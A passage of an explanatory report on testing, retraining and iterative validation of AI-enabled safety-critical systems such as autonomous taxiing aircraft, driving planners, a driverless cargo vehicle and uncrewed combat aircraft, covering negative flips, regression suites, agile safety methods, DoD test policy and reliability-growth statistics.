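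In another experiment, the testers further trained the version that met the requirement 82 percent of the time, using 20 percent more images. When the extra images covered all conditions, the overall success rate rose to 85 percent. When they came from the conditions where failures were most common, it stayed at 82 percent. When they showed only the crossing, where the aircraft had gone wrong, it fell to 73 percent.

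Fremont and colleagues considered a 14 percent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system. The training images and the tests also came from the same simulator and runway, so the improvement might be smaller at another airport.

### Cases that retraining breaks

When a patch to ordinary code adds a rule that applies only in rain, an engineer can read the code and see that decisions in dry weather stay the same, though the patch could still slow the program down. A neural network processes every image, rainy or dry, using the same weights, which are numbers set by training. Retraining it to correct the output for one image therefore shifts the output for others, and some that were barely right become wrong.

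A negative flip is a case that passed before an update and fails after it. An average can hide many of them. TaxiNet's success rate rose from 55.2 to 82 percent, but those figures alone are consistent with anything from no negative flips to the loss of almost a third of the runs that used to succeed. To count the flips, a team has to run both versions under identical conditions.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, made this comparison for two planners, programs that choose a vehicle's path. They updated each planner on recorded drives in seven steps, with a different group of scenarios at each step. They then ran the original and final versions in the same 56 simulated scenarios:

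| Planner and method of updating | Passed before | Newly failed | Newly passed | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 32 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| PlanTF, small added layers only | 32 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| PlanTF, added layers, with examples from earlier steps | 32 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Diffusion Planner, all weights | 48 | 14 | 3 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added layers only | 48 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
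| Diffusion Planner, added layers, with examples from earlier steps | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 |

The updates broke between 2 and 59 percent of the scenarios that had passed. These rates come from a small set of scenarios and depend heavily on how the updates are done. The Diffusion Planner's driving score fell from 0.823 before any update to 0.318 after the last one, but only to 0.776 when it went through the same steps in reverse order with added layers only. The updates added new kinds of data and did not target known failures, so a careful repair might do less damage.

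A quick comparison with recorded human driving can fail to show that an update made a planner drive worse. In half of the 12 main PlanTF runs, the updated planner's paths were closer to the recorded human paths than the original planner's were, but in all 12 the updated planner drove worse than the original once its own actions affected what happened next.

Methods designed for repair have the same difficulty. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) compares 16 of them on image classifiers. One method corrected 36.49 percent of a classifier's errors but introduced new errors on 12.39 percent of the test images. The classifier had originally been wrong on about a third of the images, so the method introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. Methods corrected more than 5 percent of the errors without reducing overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 trials. Those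 that introduced fewer new errors usually corrected fewer existing ones.

Such percentages can have different denominators, which matters when comparing them. The 2025 study divides the number of negative flips by the number of all test cases, whereas *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of cases that the old version got right. PlanTF's nine flips in the third row of the table are 16 percent by the first measure and 28 percent by the second.

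Teams can limit the damage by mixing old examples into the new training data, as the Diffusion Planner's last row suggests. They can also train fewer weights. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that this preserved more of what driving models had learned but did little for rare situations. Longer training does not replace these measures, and in *MindDrive* (2025) too many further rounds cut a driving model's success rate from 55.09 to 45.12 percent. If some errors matter more than others, teams can design the training objective to protect the important cases. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for one class of car images at Fujitsu.

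A retrained system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained driving models to cope with pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. After each round, they generated more examples of the conditions in which the model still failed. They paired every scene with a copy that had no pedestrian, and rejected any version of the model that braked too often in the copies or whose error on ordinary driving rose by more than 10 percent. After five rounds, one model avoided a collision in 76.5 percent of new test scenes, up from 39.0 percent. Training without the paired copies raised the figure to 94.4 percent, but only because the model braked indiscriminately.

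Even the accepted models had learned only part of the desired behaviour. They slowed before reaching the parked vehicle but still braked too little once the pedestrian appeared. On a full-sized car, safe passages rose from one in five to four in five. With so few runs, a gain that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

### Deciding what to test again

A team can't repeat every test after every change, so engineers use change-impact analysis to choose which tests to repeat. They trace which components use the changed component's output, which share its computer or sensors, and which requirements depend on any of them. They then repeat the tests that cover those components and requirements.

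The trace has to include components whose code hasn't changed. In some driving systems, a perception network passes the planner a long list of numbers instead of named objects. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, point out that a retrained perception network may represent the same street with different numbers, which an unchanged planner then misinterprets. They inserted a small translating layer between the two. In the hardest case it preserved over 91 percent of the original driving score, and adapting the system took 0.91 hours instead of 22.18. The remaining loss is a reason to retest the whole system even after such a repair.

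A regression suite is the set of tests that a team runs after changing a system. The Department of Defense recommends including tests with invalid or unexpected inputs, to check that the system still handles failures consistently after each code change. The team should also add a test for each failure it has repaired. Repeating only the original failure is a weak test, because a patch may work for a crate at one distance and fail for the same crate a metre further away. The suite should therefore include variations of each failure, but these are hard to create. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used language models to create 180 variations of 30 failures in the driving program Autoware. Of these, 94 produced a failure of some kind, but reviewers could confirm the original cause in only 65. In one example, a variation on a collision ended with the vehicle running a red light,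 so passing that test would not show whether a patch had fixed the cause of the collision.

Negative flips occur where the old version succeeded, so known failures are little help in finding them. Sheng and Lu looked for signs, such as low confidence or a large change in the output, that would predict negative flips in updated language models. No sign worked best across all tasks and updates. If driving networks behave similarly, a team needs to rerun a random sample of old successes as well. If an update has broken 2 percent of them, 150 reruns have a 95 percent chance of including at least one broken case, but the chance drops to 14 percent if the update has broken one in a thousand.

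Code isolation can reduce the testing needed after a change. Engineers keep safety-critical software, such as flight control, separate from the rest and develop the two on separate platforms. The Department of Defense then accepts limited testing for changes to the noncritical software but requires thorough testing for changes to the critical software. Limited testing is justified only if the noncritical software cannot interfere with the critical software and the team has tested the separation between them. If the cargo vehicle's delivery-tracking program runs on the same computer as its obstacle detector, an update to the program that uses more processing time could delay braking even though the braking code hasn't changed. To prevent this, the engineers have to reserve processor time and memory for the detector.

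Isolated code can also affect safety through the vehicle's surroundings. A new route planner might send the vehicle down steeper hills, where its brakes overheat. The braking program is unchanged, but it now runs in conditions nobody has tested, so the route planner should count as critical. Parts of a single neural network cannot be isolated in this way, because the network uses the same weights in critical and noncritical situations.

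### Using language models to run the cycle

Much of this work consists of writing scenarios, setting up simulators and reading logs. In *AutonomyLens*, Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose using language models for a large part of it. A developer might ask to test whether a drone can follow a missing person through a forested canyon in gusty wind with poor satellite positioning. One model drafts a structured scenario, and another translates it into commands for a particular simulator. The system then runs the test and records the drone's behaviour alongside the changing wind and signal quality. If the drone loses the person, a model generates possible explanations and follow-up tests, for example with stronger gusts or an earlier loss of signal.

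Agrawal and colleagues describe an early design and report no measured results. From initial interviews with practitioners, they estimate that such automation could save 50 to 80 percent of the effort. They warn that a model may invent a convincing explanation or settle on one cause when a failure had several. They want every explanation to point to specific moments in the recording, and they treat each output as a proposal for a developer to review.

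The *Bug2Scenario* results come closest to measuring one step between a failure and a redesign. Just over a third of the reviewed variations clearly preserved the original cause, and people had to watch videos and read recordings to identify them. That experiment used models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. Human review would still be worthwhile, because a plausible but wrong diagnosis could lead engineers to retrain a network when the fault was in the brakes.

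### A bug hunt or assurance

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) objected to this way of working if it only means testing a vehicle, watching it fail, patching it and testing it again. They called this a bug hunt and argued that making large numbers of autonomous vehicles safe requires a more methodical approach. They started from the V-shaped model.

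The objection is serious, because a list of repaired faults does not show how many remain. One team may have fixed 100 of 110 faults and another 100 of 1,000, yet their lists would be equally long. A round of tests that finds nothing new is only weak evidence that few faults remain, since the testers may have run out of ideas. Retraining makes the problem worse, because each repair can introduce new faults.

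A team should treat each failure as an example of a class of failures. At TaxiNet's crossing, the narrow repair was to add images of that crossing. The wider fault is that the system depends on a centreline it may not be able to see. Worn paint, snow or a crossing at another airport could cause the same problem. Boeing's requirement specified a distance from the centreline but not what the aircraft should do when the line is hidden. A better correction would add that rule and revise the hazard analysis (the study of how a system could cause harm and what should prevent it) to include missing markings and a safeguard such as stopping. The Department of Defense similarly recommends that testers regularly review past failures for patterns and systemic problems.

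This answers much of the objection, provided that the team tests the correction on members of the class that it didn't use to design the correction. Luo and colleagues kept a set of scenes out of every training decision for this purpose. For TaxiNet, it would mean testing on runways and crossings that were new to the network. If the correction passes such tests, the team can explain why a particular hazard is under control, and an outsider can check the explanation. The objection still applies to undiscovered classes, including the rare failures that tend to remain after many rounds of repair.

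## Adapting agile development to systems that can cause harm

Most software companies already use agile development, which works in short cycles of change and testing. On its own, this practice is close to the bug hunt that Koopman and Wagner criticised, because a team can release a program, wait for complaints and patch it within days. That is tolerable when a fault garbles an invoice, but a fault in the driverless cargo vehicle could injure someone before anybody reports it. The vehicle's developers can keep the short cycles, but they have to find dangerous faults themselves before release.

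### Ordinary agile practice

An agile team works in iterations of one to four weeks, often called sprints. It keeps a backlog, a list of wanted changes in order of priority, and takes as many items from the top as it can finish in one iteration. At the end of the iteration, it shows working software to the people who will use it and reorders the backlog according to their reactions. The team also agrees on a definition of done, a checklist that every item must satisfy. The checklist typically requires that a second programmer has read the code and that all tests pass.

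Many agile teams use continuous integration and delivery, which means merging small changes often, testing each automatically and releasing those that pass. If a test fails after someone has changed twenty lines, the cause is probably close to those lines, which makes it easier to find than if the test had followed six months of work.

The Department of Defense (DoD) recommends this practice to its software developers and testers, though it expects a big change for its test organisations. Its main reason is that a commander may need new tactics quickly when an enemy changes theirs. New versions may be delivered only to the supplier's testers, to simulators or to developmental testers, rather than to the battlefield. DoD's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) covers the related practice of DevSecOps, which joins development, security and operations in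 one continuous process.

A website's developers can release a change to one visitor in a hundred and withdraw it within minutes if something goes wrong. They also test on much the same computers that run the finished product. The cargo vehicle's developers have neither advantage, because a collision can't be undone and most of their tests run in a simulation that may be inaccurate.

### One change on its way to the vehicle

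Suppose the cargo vehicle's programmers want to cut the braking delay in cluttered scenes from 0.8 seconds back to 0.5. They propose that the detection program should examine only a strip of the camera image around the planned path whenever many objects are in view. The change has to pass five gates:

| Gate | What the team runs | How often | What blocks the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Tests of single functions, code analysis, a search for missing safety records | On every change, in ten minutes | Any failed test or missing record |
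| Simulation | A regression suite of 100,000 runs, plus new scenes | Every night, in about 100 minutes | Failures where the old version succeeded |
| Hardware bench | 360 real-time runs with the onboard computer and real brakes | One night a week | Braking that starts after more than half a second |
| Track trial | 60 runs with dummies | Three days a month | A collision in a condition that looked safe, or a mismatch with the simulation |
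| Release | A review of all the evidence, then a few supervised vehicles | Every three months | An unresolved hazard, or evidence from a different version |

The first gate rejects the change within minutes because the programmer has not recorded which hazards it affects, even though the code works. When the team checks for affected hazards, it finds a new one. A pedestrian who steps in from the side stays outside the strip until the last moment. The engineers add this to the hazard analysis, and the testers write 200 simulated scenes in which someone enters from the side.

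In that night's simulation, the vehicle hits the pedestrian in 30 scenes that the old version handled. The programmers widen the strip and have the program examine the full image twice a second, which fixes all 30. On the bench, the computer usually starts braking within half a second. But when a full scan coincides with a route calculation, it takes 0.7 seconds, and at 10 metres per second the vehicle travels two metres further. This problem could not appear in the simulation, which assumed a fixed delay. The engineers reserve processor time for the detector and wait a week for the next bench night, when the change passes. They then include it in the monthly track trial. The programmers wrote the first version of the change in an afternoon, but the change took about a month to reach the track.

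Software companies often block a change if even one automated test fails. In a simulation with random variation, this rule causes too many false alarms. Suppose the vehicle stops 99 percent of the time in each of the 1,790 single-obstacle conditions that it nearly always passes. If the standard allows at most two failures in 50 runs, each condition will fail by chance about 1.4 percent of the time. About 25 conditions would then fail every night even if nobody had changed anything, and engineers who get used to dismissing false alarms will eventually dismiss a real one. The team can instead rerun the failed conditions 1,000 times each, which takes another 25 minutes, and block the change only if a failure rate has clearly risen.

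Changes also accumulate while waiting for the slow gates. If the team merges ten changes a week, each monthly trial covers 40. When a trial reveals a failure that occurs only on the track, the team can search for the responsible change by testing the version halfway through the 40, then repeatedly halving the remaining range, for up to six rounds. If the failure occurs in 30 percent of runs, the team needs nine runs without a failure to clear a version, as in the earlier example of the crate. The search could take 54 runs, or nearly three days of track time. Running the automated checks more often would not shorten it. The team would gain more by working out, after every failure on the track, which faster gate could have caught it and adding a test there.

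### Safety work inside each iteration

Agile teams like to postpone decisions until they know more, but they can postpone decisions about hazards only up to a point, because the first design already depends on those decisions. Before the first iteration, the cargo vehicle's engineers need to know what the vehicle must never do and how it can come to a safe stop. In each iteration, they check whether any item on the list adds a hazard, makes one more likely or weakens a safeguard. For most items the answer is no, and the check takes minutes.

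A team that checks changes one at a time can miss a gradual decline. If ten changes each add 0.03 seconds to the braking delay, each lengthens the stopping distance from 10 metres per second by only 30 centimetres, which may look negligible, but together they add three metres. The team should therefore also compare the current version with the last one it analysed in full.

Safety evidence belongs in the definition of done. For the strip change, this evidence includes the new hazard, the requirement that addresses it, and the tests of that requirement with their results, all tied to the exact version of the software. It also includes approval from someone who did not write the code. A team that leaves this work for later will have quick iterations followed by months of paperwork, and will find gaps in its evidence when they are expensive to fill. Such late discovery is also the main fault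 of linear validation. Doing the work in each iteration leaves time for fewer features. Tools can compile much of the record, but a person still has to judge whether the tests cover the hazard.

Testers need to be involved from the first iteration, partly to make sure that the system keeps the records they need. For AI-enabled systems, DoD's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) recommends early involvement because engineers keep refining a learned model from the start of development. It also warns that rapid changes to a system's configuration make it harder to generalise from any one test.

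Hardware can't change this quickly. The Department of Defense expects some test events to follow the hardware schedule and others the faster software schedule, but it wants every event to consider both hardware and software. Suppose the cargo vehicle gets new software every month but a new camera only once a year. After a few years, the fleet might contain three camera models and two types of brake, which makes six combinations. The 360 bench runs would then be split into 60 for each combination. The team can reduce the work by retiring old parts or by requiring every camera to deliver images in the same format, but it can't assume that software proven with one camera will work with another.

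### Agile methods that keep part of the V

In the 2010s, Norwegian researchers adapted Scrum, a widely used agile method, for software that has to meet IEC 61508, a general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. In their version, SafeScrum, engineers still define the system, analyse its hazards and derive the safety requirements at the beginning, and validate the complete system at the end. Only the software work in between runs in sprints. The team keeps its safety requirements in a separate backlog, linked to the ordinary items that affect them, so programmers can reorder features without losing track of a safety requirement. An independent assessor can examine the evidence as it accumulates.

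This suits a system if engineers can largely foresee its hazards. It helps less with a learned detector, for which the choice of training data matters as much as the code. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) begins with that problem and compares how three groups in automated driving have handled it. A German research project called VVM kept the V-shaped model but organised its design and testing around driving scenarios. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses simulation and test drives to predict its vehicles' safety before release, then checks the predictions against experience on the road. In each round it develops and qualifies both its process and its product, which Ullrich and colleagues compare to two Vs in a row.

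Tesla's approach moves furthest from the V-model. Its engineers train a network on an initial dataset and run it silently in customers' cars, where it makes predictions but controls nothing. More than 200 triggers pick out moments when it has probably made a mistake. The company adds these cases to its training data and tests, retrains the network and runs the new version silently again. This finds unusual cases efficiently, but as Ullrich and colleagues point out, letting the network drive requires a safety argument, and Tesla has given no details of one.

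Their own iterative data-based V-model is meant to combine the strengths of all three. Developers follow the V from specification to validation but repeat it throughout the product's life, and the process formally includes both real and synthetic data. The model is intended as a general framework, so each developer has to supply the safety argument.

Erz's (2026) dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, stays closer to the car industry's rules. Its agile safety process for highly automated driving builds on ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as designed but are inadequate for a situation. Erz adds an operating concept, defined operating conditions, scenarios and legal requirements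 to the standards' safety life cycle. An approach called SafeDevOps then makes the process iterative. The vehicle's safety matures in increments that follow the carmaker's development schedule, and the process continues through operation and maintenance until the vehicle is retired.

| Method | What it keeps from the linear model | What the team repeats | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeScrum | Hazard analysis at the start, validation at the end | The software work | How to judge a learned component |
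| Iterative data-based V-model | The order of work in the V | The whole V, with new data | The safety argument |
| SafeDevOps | The standards' safety life cycle and the carmaker's schedule | Development and safety work, including during use | Results on a real vehicle |

SafeScrum's main weakness for the cargo vehicle would be in handling the many requirements that emerge late. The other two methods allow for these better but have less practical evidence behind them. Ullrich and colleagues only sketch an academic example, and Erz's case study is a simulated motorway pilot. Neither example can show that a company using the method would build a safer vehicle than one using the old V-model.

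### Testing as a continuum

The Department of Defense wants its test organisations to make a similar change. Traditionally a weapon went in sequence through early research, the supplier's tests, developmental testing, operational testing and follow-up tests, and each stage mainly supported one official decision. Testers would instead test as often as the system changes and supply information to whoever makes the next decision, from the first study of a mission until long after deployment. The department calls this approach "test and evaluation as a continuum".

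The department describes this as a "campaign of learning". Engineers would decide what they need to find out, regardless of when officials approve funding or production. They would also classify data by its context and use instead of by who collected it. For the cargo vehicle, a supplier's bench run and a government track run could go into the same record about the braking delay. Under the old arrangement, the government's testers might never see the supplier's data.

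The department acknowledges a conflict between the speed and the quality of testing. Independent testers have to report in time to influence decisions without making their conclusions less credible. If they are too slow, soldiers get outdated systems or wait longer for improvements. Releasing an update without adequate test results exposes its users to the risk of undiscovered faults.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the cargo vehicle fails in fewer than 1 percent of track runs, a team needs 299 randomly chosen runs without a failure. At twenty runs a day, that takes fifteen working days. If new software arrives every week, the team completes only 100 runs per version. Even if none of them fail, it can show with the same confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 percent. To reach the 1 percent target, the team can release less often, build more tracks, or argue that results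 from the previous version still apply, which is the cheapest option but also the easiest to get wrong.

The department also lists practical obstacles to continuous testing. Contracts may not provide for it, larger systems make it harder to sustain, and current policy does not always support it. The department adds that it may be optimistic to expect the supplier's testing, developmental testing, operational testing and operator training to fit together efficiently.

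### How far weapons programmes have adopted it

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, compares the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test iteratively, share digital models of the product with testers and keep asking users for feedback. The policies partly reflected these practices for software programmes and urgent purchases, but largely did not for the two purchasing routes that account for most spending on weapons. Cybersecurity was one exception, because every programme has to test it iteratively.

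The auditors also examined eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that any had put the practices into effect. Officials in nearly half of the programmes said they had not consulted testers when drawing up their acquisition strategy, the plan for buying and developing the weapon. This omission can cause delays. Air Force testers told GAO that they sometimes needed an extra year of negotiations to get data and models from a supplier. Navy testers said that programme managers had little incentive to contact them early and often put off testing while they dealt with other problems.

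GAO found that testing as a continuum was neither part of policy nor in use across the Pentagon. The guidebook on autonomous systems does not change this by itself, because programmes are free to ignore its advice. GAO limited its audit to policies for the same reason.

The Army and the Air Force agreed with the recommendations GAO addressed to them. The Navy rejected one that called for formal agreements on user feedback, arguing that its policy already required collaboration with the fleet. The Navy and the Pentagon also complained that GAO was unfairly blaming testing for delays. GAO replied that this was not its intention, and said testing was often the "canary in the coal mine" for programmes that had been too optimistic from the start.

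The audit is good evidence that adoption has been slow, but much weaker evidence that adoption would help. GAO measured how closely documents matched commercial practice, rather than whether programmes that test iteratively deliver sooner or have fewer accidents. The Pentagon asked for an estimate of costs and savings, but GAO did not provide one. The companies GAO uses as models also don't usually have to test their products against an enemy.

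### One test team or separate ones

It seems natural for a single team to do all the testing if testing is continuous. Air Force officials told GAO that testers traditionally withheld their findings until they had signed the final report, so engineers kept building around faults that testers already knew about. A single team can report a late braking command the same afternoon. It doesn't repeat tests merely because another office ran them, and it gets to know the system well enough to spot odd behaviour. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues for a related reform, in which validated evidence from developmental testing would count towards operational findings earlier in a system's life.

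Testers who work closely with developers can lose their independence. If they help design a repair, they later have to judge their own work. They also share the developers' deadlines and may come to share their assumptions, so that nobody thinks to test on an unpaved road, for example. Developmental tests are often run with specialists at hand, and officials cannot use them to predict how a tired crew will manage at night.

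Sharing every test with the developers weakens the tests too. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the cargo vehicle's software on the same 100 scenes, and every version has a true success rate of 90 percent. If their results vary independently, the best version will typically pass about 95 scenes. The developers would choose it and believe they had improved the software, though it would do no better than the others on new scenes.

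Engineers need results quickly, and an evaluation can be independent without hiding results from them. But the judgement of whether the system is good enough has to stay separate from development. The people who make it need their own budget, access to all the raw data and some test scenes that the developers have never seen. QinetiQ's evaluation of other companies' network-defence agents is a small example of this separation.

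This separation requires money and staff. By law, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the operational test plans of major programmes. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered that office to drop any duties the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. A further order in November called for less oversight of testing across the department. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess the effects. Faster testing makes the outside check more important, because a shared team will make more decisions between formal reviews.

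### Code written with AI

AI tools let programmers produce changes faster, which puts more pressure on every later checkpoint. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages the use of AI but treats the resulting code as "unverified input", according to Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). Developers remain fully accountable for the code, which must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by hand. A human must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function.

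Teams must also record which models, versions and significant data sets they used to generate or test software. If a model turned out to make a particular mistake repeatedly, engineers could then find every program that might contain it.

The rules depend on the team correctly deciding what is critical. If the cargo vehicle's team overlooks the route planner's effect on the brakes and classes the planner as noncritical, an AI-generated change to it doesn't need the special approval. Reviewers also have limited time. If AI raises the number of changed lines from 2,000 to 20,000 a week, and a careful reviewer reads 200 an hour, the work grows from ten hours a week to a hundred. Unless the team decides to add reviewers or limit changes, its reviews will become more superficial.

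### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that its computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. It first flew in this role in the 1990s. In August 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA and the Air Force then used the X-62A to test whether such programs could fly a real aircraft.

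AI software first controlled the X-62A in December 2022. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the aircraft flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, at first in defensive positions and later head-on, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and could switch the AI off, but did not have to during the dogfights.

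The team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, a fast pace for software that controls a fighter. Line counts are a poor measure of how important each change was, but the project shows that a team can revise learned flight software between flights and keep flying. Its safeguards made this possible. A pilot who can take over limits the damage a bad version can do, so the team could fly versions it would not have trusted without that safeguard.

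For the same reason, the flights are weak evidence that the system would be safe without a pilot. The software kept changing, so the flights do not amount to 21 tests of any one version. Even 21 flights with identical software and no takeovers would be compatible with a pilot having to step in on up to 13 percent of flights.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, with no safety pilot on board. The Air Force has been testing two designs, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril.

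On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was destroyed. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new, high-performance design for the prototype. Ground tests and an exercise with the YFQ-44A continued while flights were paused. Flights resumed on 21 May, after a safety review and software changes.

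In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force official in charge, presents the episode as a success that confirmed the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". His argument is reasonable, because the crash exposed the fault before any squadron depended on the aircraft, and losing a prototype with nobody aboard does much less harm than losing an aircraft in combat. Having a second design also kept the programme moving. But the error had passed every check before takeoff, and a quick return to flight doesn't show what else those checks might miss. The useful follow-up would be to find the least expensive check that could have caught the error.

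The argument also depends on testing staying ahead of production. Four weeks after flights resumed, the Air Force cleared its first such aircraft for production and gave contracts to both companies (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*), but important tests were still to come. In October the Air Force announced that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). News came at the start of December that a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay over the Mojave Desert at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Such a test can confirm that the aircraft releases the missile properly, but not that the whole system would find and hit a real aircraft trying to escape.

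If later tests reveal a software fault, the Air Force can update the aircraft it has already bought. A fault in the structure or the sensors would be much more expensive to correct, and the Air Force wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032.

In early December, two aircraft of each design flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's experimental unit, who said in September that the exercise would include the first live demonstration of the complete chain of actions. He expected to learn whether the radio and the targeting button worked, and hoped that pilots would begin to trust the aircraft.

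The Department of Defense distinguishes trust, which is a feeling that varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, which testers can measure. Pilots may come to trust an uncrewed aircraft after a few good flights beside it, but that is far too few to measure how often the aircraft will do something dangerous, and the next software update may change that rate.

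## Measuring progress when the system keeps changing

The redesign loop should make a system fail less often, and the people who pay for it or certify it want to know by how much. Dividing all failures by all test hours mixes the current version's results with those of earlier versions, but discarding the older results may leave too little evidence to judge the current version. Statisticians have methods for both situations, though each depends on assumptions that frequent changes can violate.

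### A curve for falling failure rates

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find failures and correct them. The usual model goes back to an observation by Duane in 1964, which the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, describes. When Duane plotted the average number of failures per test hour against the number of hours, with both on logarithmic scales, the points tended to fall on a straight line. Larry Crow of the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) turned this into a statistical model, known as Crow-AMSAA. The expected number of failures by test hour t is

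N(t) = λt^β,

where λ sets the scale and β the shape of the curve. With β = 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate. With β below 1, they become rarer, and with β above 1, more frequent. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve:

λβt^(β−1).

Suppose engineers drive the driverless cargo vehicle for 400 hours and correct faults as they find them, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. The model gives √400 = 20 failures, an average of one every 20 hours. But ten of them occur in the first 100 hours and the other ten in the next 300. The current failure rate is 0.5/√400 = 0.025 per hour, or one failure every 40 hours. The 20-hour average is half as long because it includes failures from before the repairs.

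The team can use the same curve to estimate how much more testing it needs. To reach 80 hours between failures, it needs 1,600 test hours in total, because at β = 0.5 doubling the time between failures requires four times the total test time. These figures are rough because, with only 20 failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the current time between failures runs from about 20 to 75 hours.

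Managers can use the curve to check whether a project is on schedule. In an example from the handbook, a system has to reach 70 hours between failures after 1,875 hours of testing, and the planned curve puts it at about 60 hours after 1,000. The analysts simulated 2,500 projects that followed the plan exactly. By chance, a fifth of these had an estimate of about 46 hours or less at that point, so a real project with an estimate that low receives a warning. The handbook calls such an estimate strong evidence that the project is off course, which seems too strong because one in five projects that were following the plan would get the same warning.

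Extrapolating the curve far into the future is risky. With β below 1, the calculated failure rate approaches zero if testing continues long enough, but real repairs have limits. Suppose the cargo vehicle starts with 0.05 failures per hour, of which 0.01 come from a bought-in radio that the team can't change. Suppose also that a typical repair removes 70 percent of a fault's failure rate, a figure the handbook uses as an illustration. Even if the team finds and repairs every other fault, the rate will be

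0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.022 per hour,

or one failure every 45 hours. The handbook calls this limit the growth potential. To exceed it, the team has to replace the radio or make better repairs.

### What breaks the curve

The Crow-AMSAA model is meant for tracking reliability within one test phase, not across phases, according to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a guide to reliability software. The model's smooth curve suits a system that undergoes many small repairs under much the same test conditions, whereas in iterative testing the team deliberately widens the conditions.

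Suppose the first 400 hours were all in daylight, and the vehicle now fails once every 40 hours in those conditions. The team then spends half its time on night runs, where the vehicle fails once every 10 hours. The overall rate becomes (0.025 + 0.1)/2 = 0.0625 per hour, so the interval between failures drops from 40 hours to 16 although the vehicle is unchanged. A team that went back to easy daytime routes would appear to make rapid progress. The team can avoid both errors by keeping separate curves for day and night and weighting the current rates by how often the vehicle will drive in each. It should leave out runs from a directed search because they overrepresent unusual conditions.

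The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends growth curves for major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions. It also warns that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. This is a serious limitation for a process that adds weather, traffic and terrain in each cycle.

Growth curves also assume that the system changes in small steps that mostly improve it, and retraining can violate this assumption by causing many negative flips. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a falling trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. The prediction for the newest version matters most for safety, but the curve contains the least information about that version. If the latest update made the vehicle ten times as dangerous, the predicted rate would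 not change until the next failures occurred. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend growth curves for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

The most widely published data on driverless cars count how often a human safety driver takes over, which can be a poor measure of progress. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes fail to notice a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the software improves, they may pay less attention or trust the car more, and so intervene less often even when they should. The number of takeovers can then fall faster than the number of dangerous situations.

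If a change is big enough, the team has to start a new curve. The 2011 handbook allows this only if the test environment introduces a new set of failure types or the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. It also warns that reliability often drops significantly when a system moves from developmental to operational testing, partly because users encounter failures that the developers' tests never produced. A team that retrained a network every week and started a new curve each time would rarely have enough failures to fit one.

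### How much a clean record proves

A team may prefer to ignore the history and test only the current version. If the version fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)^n.

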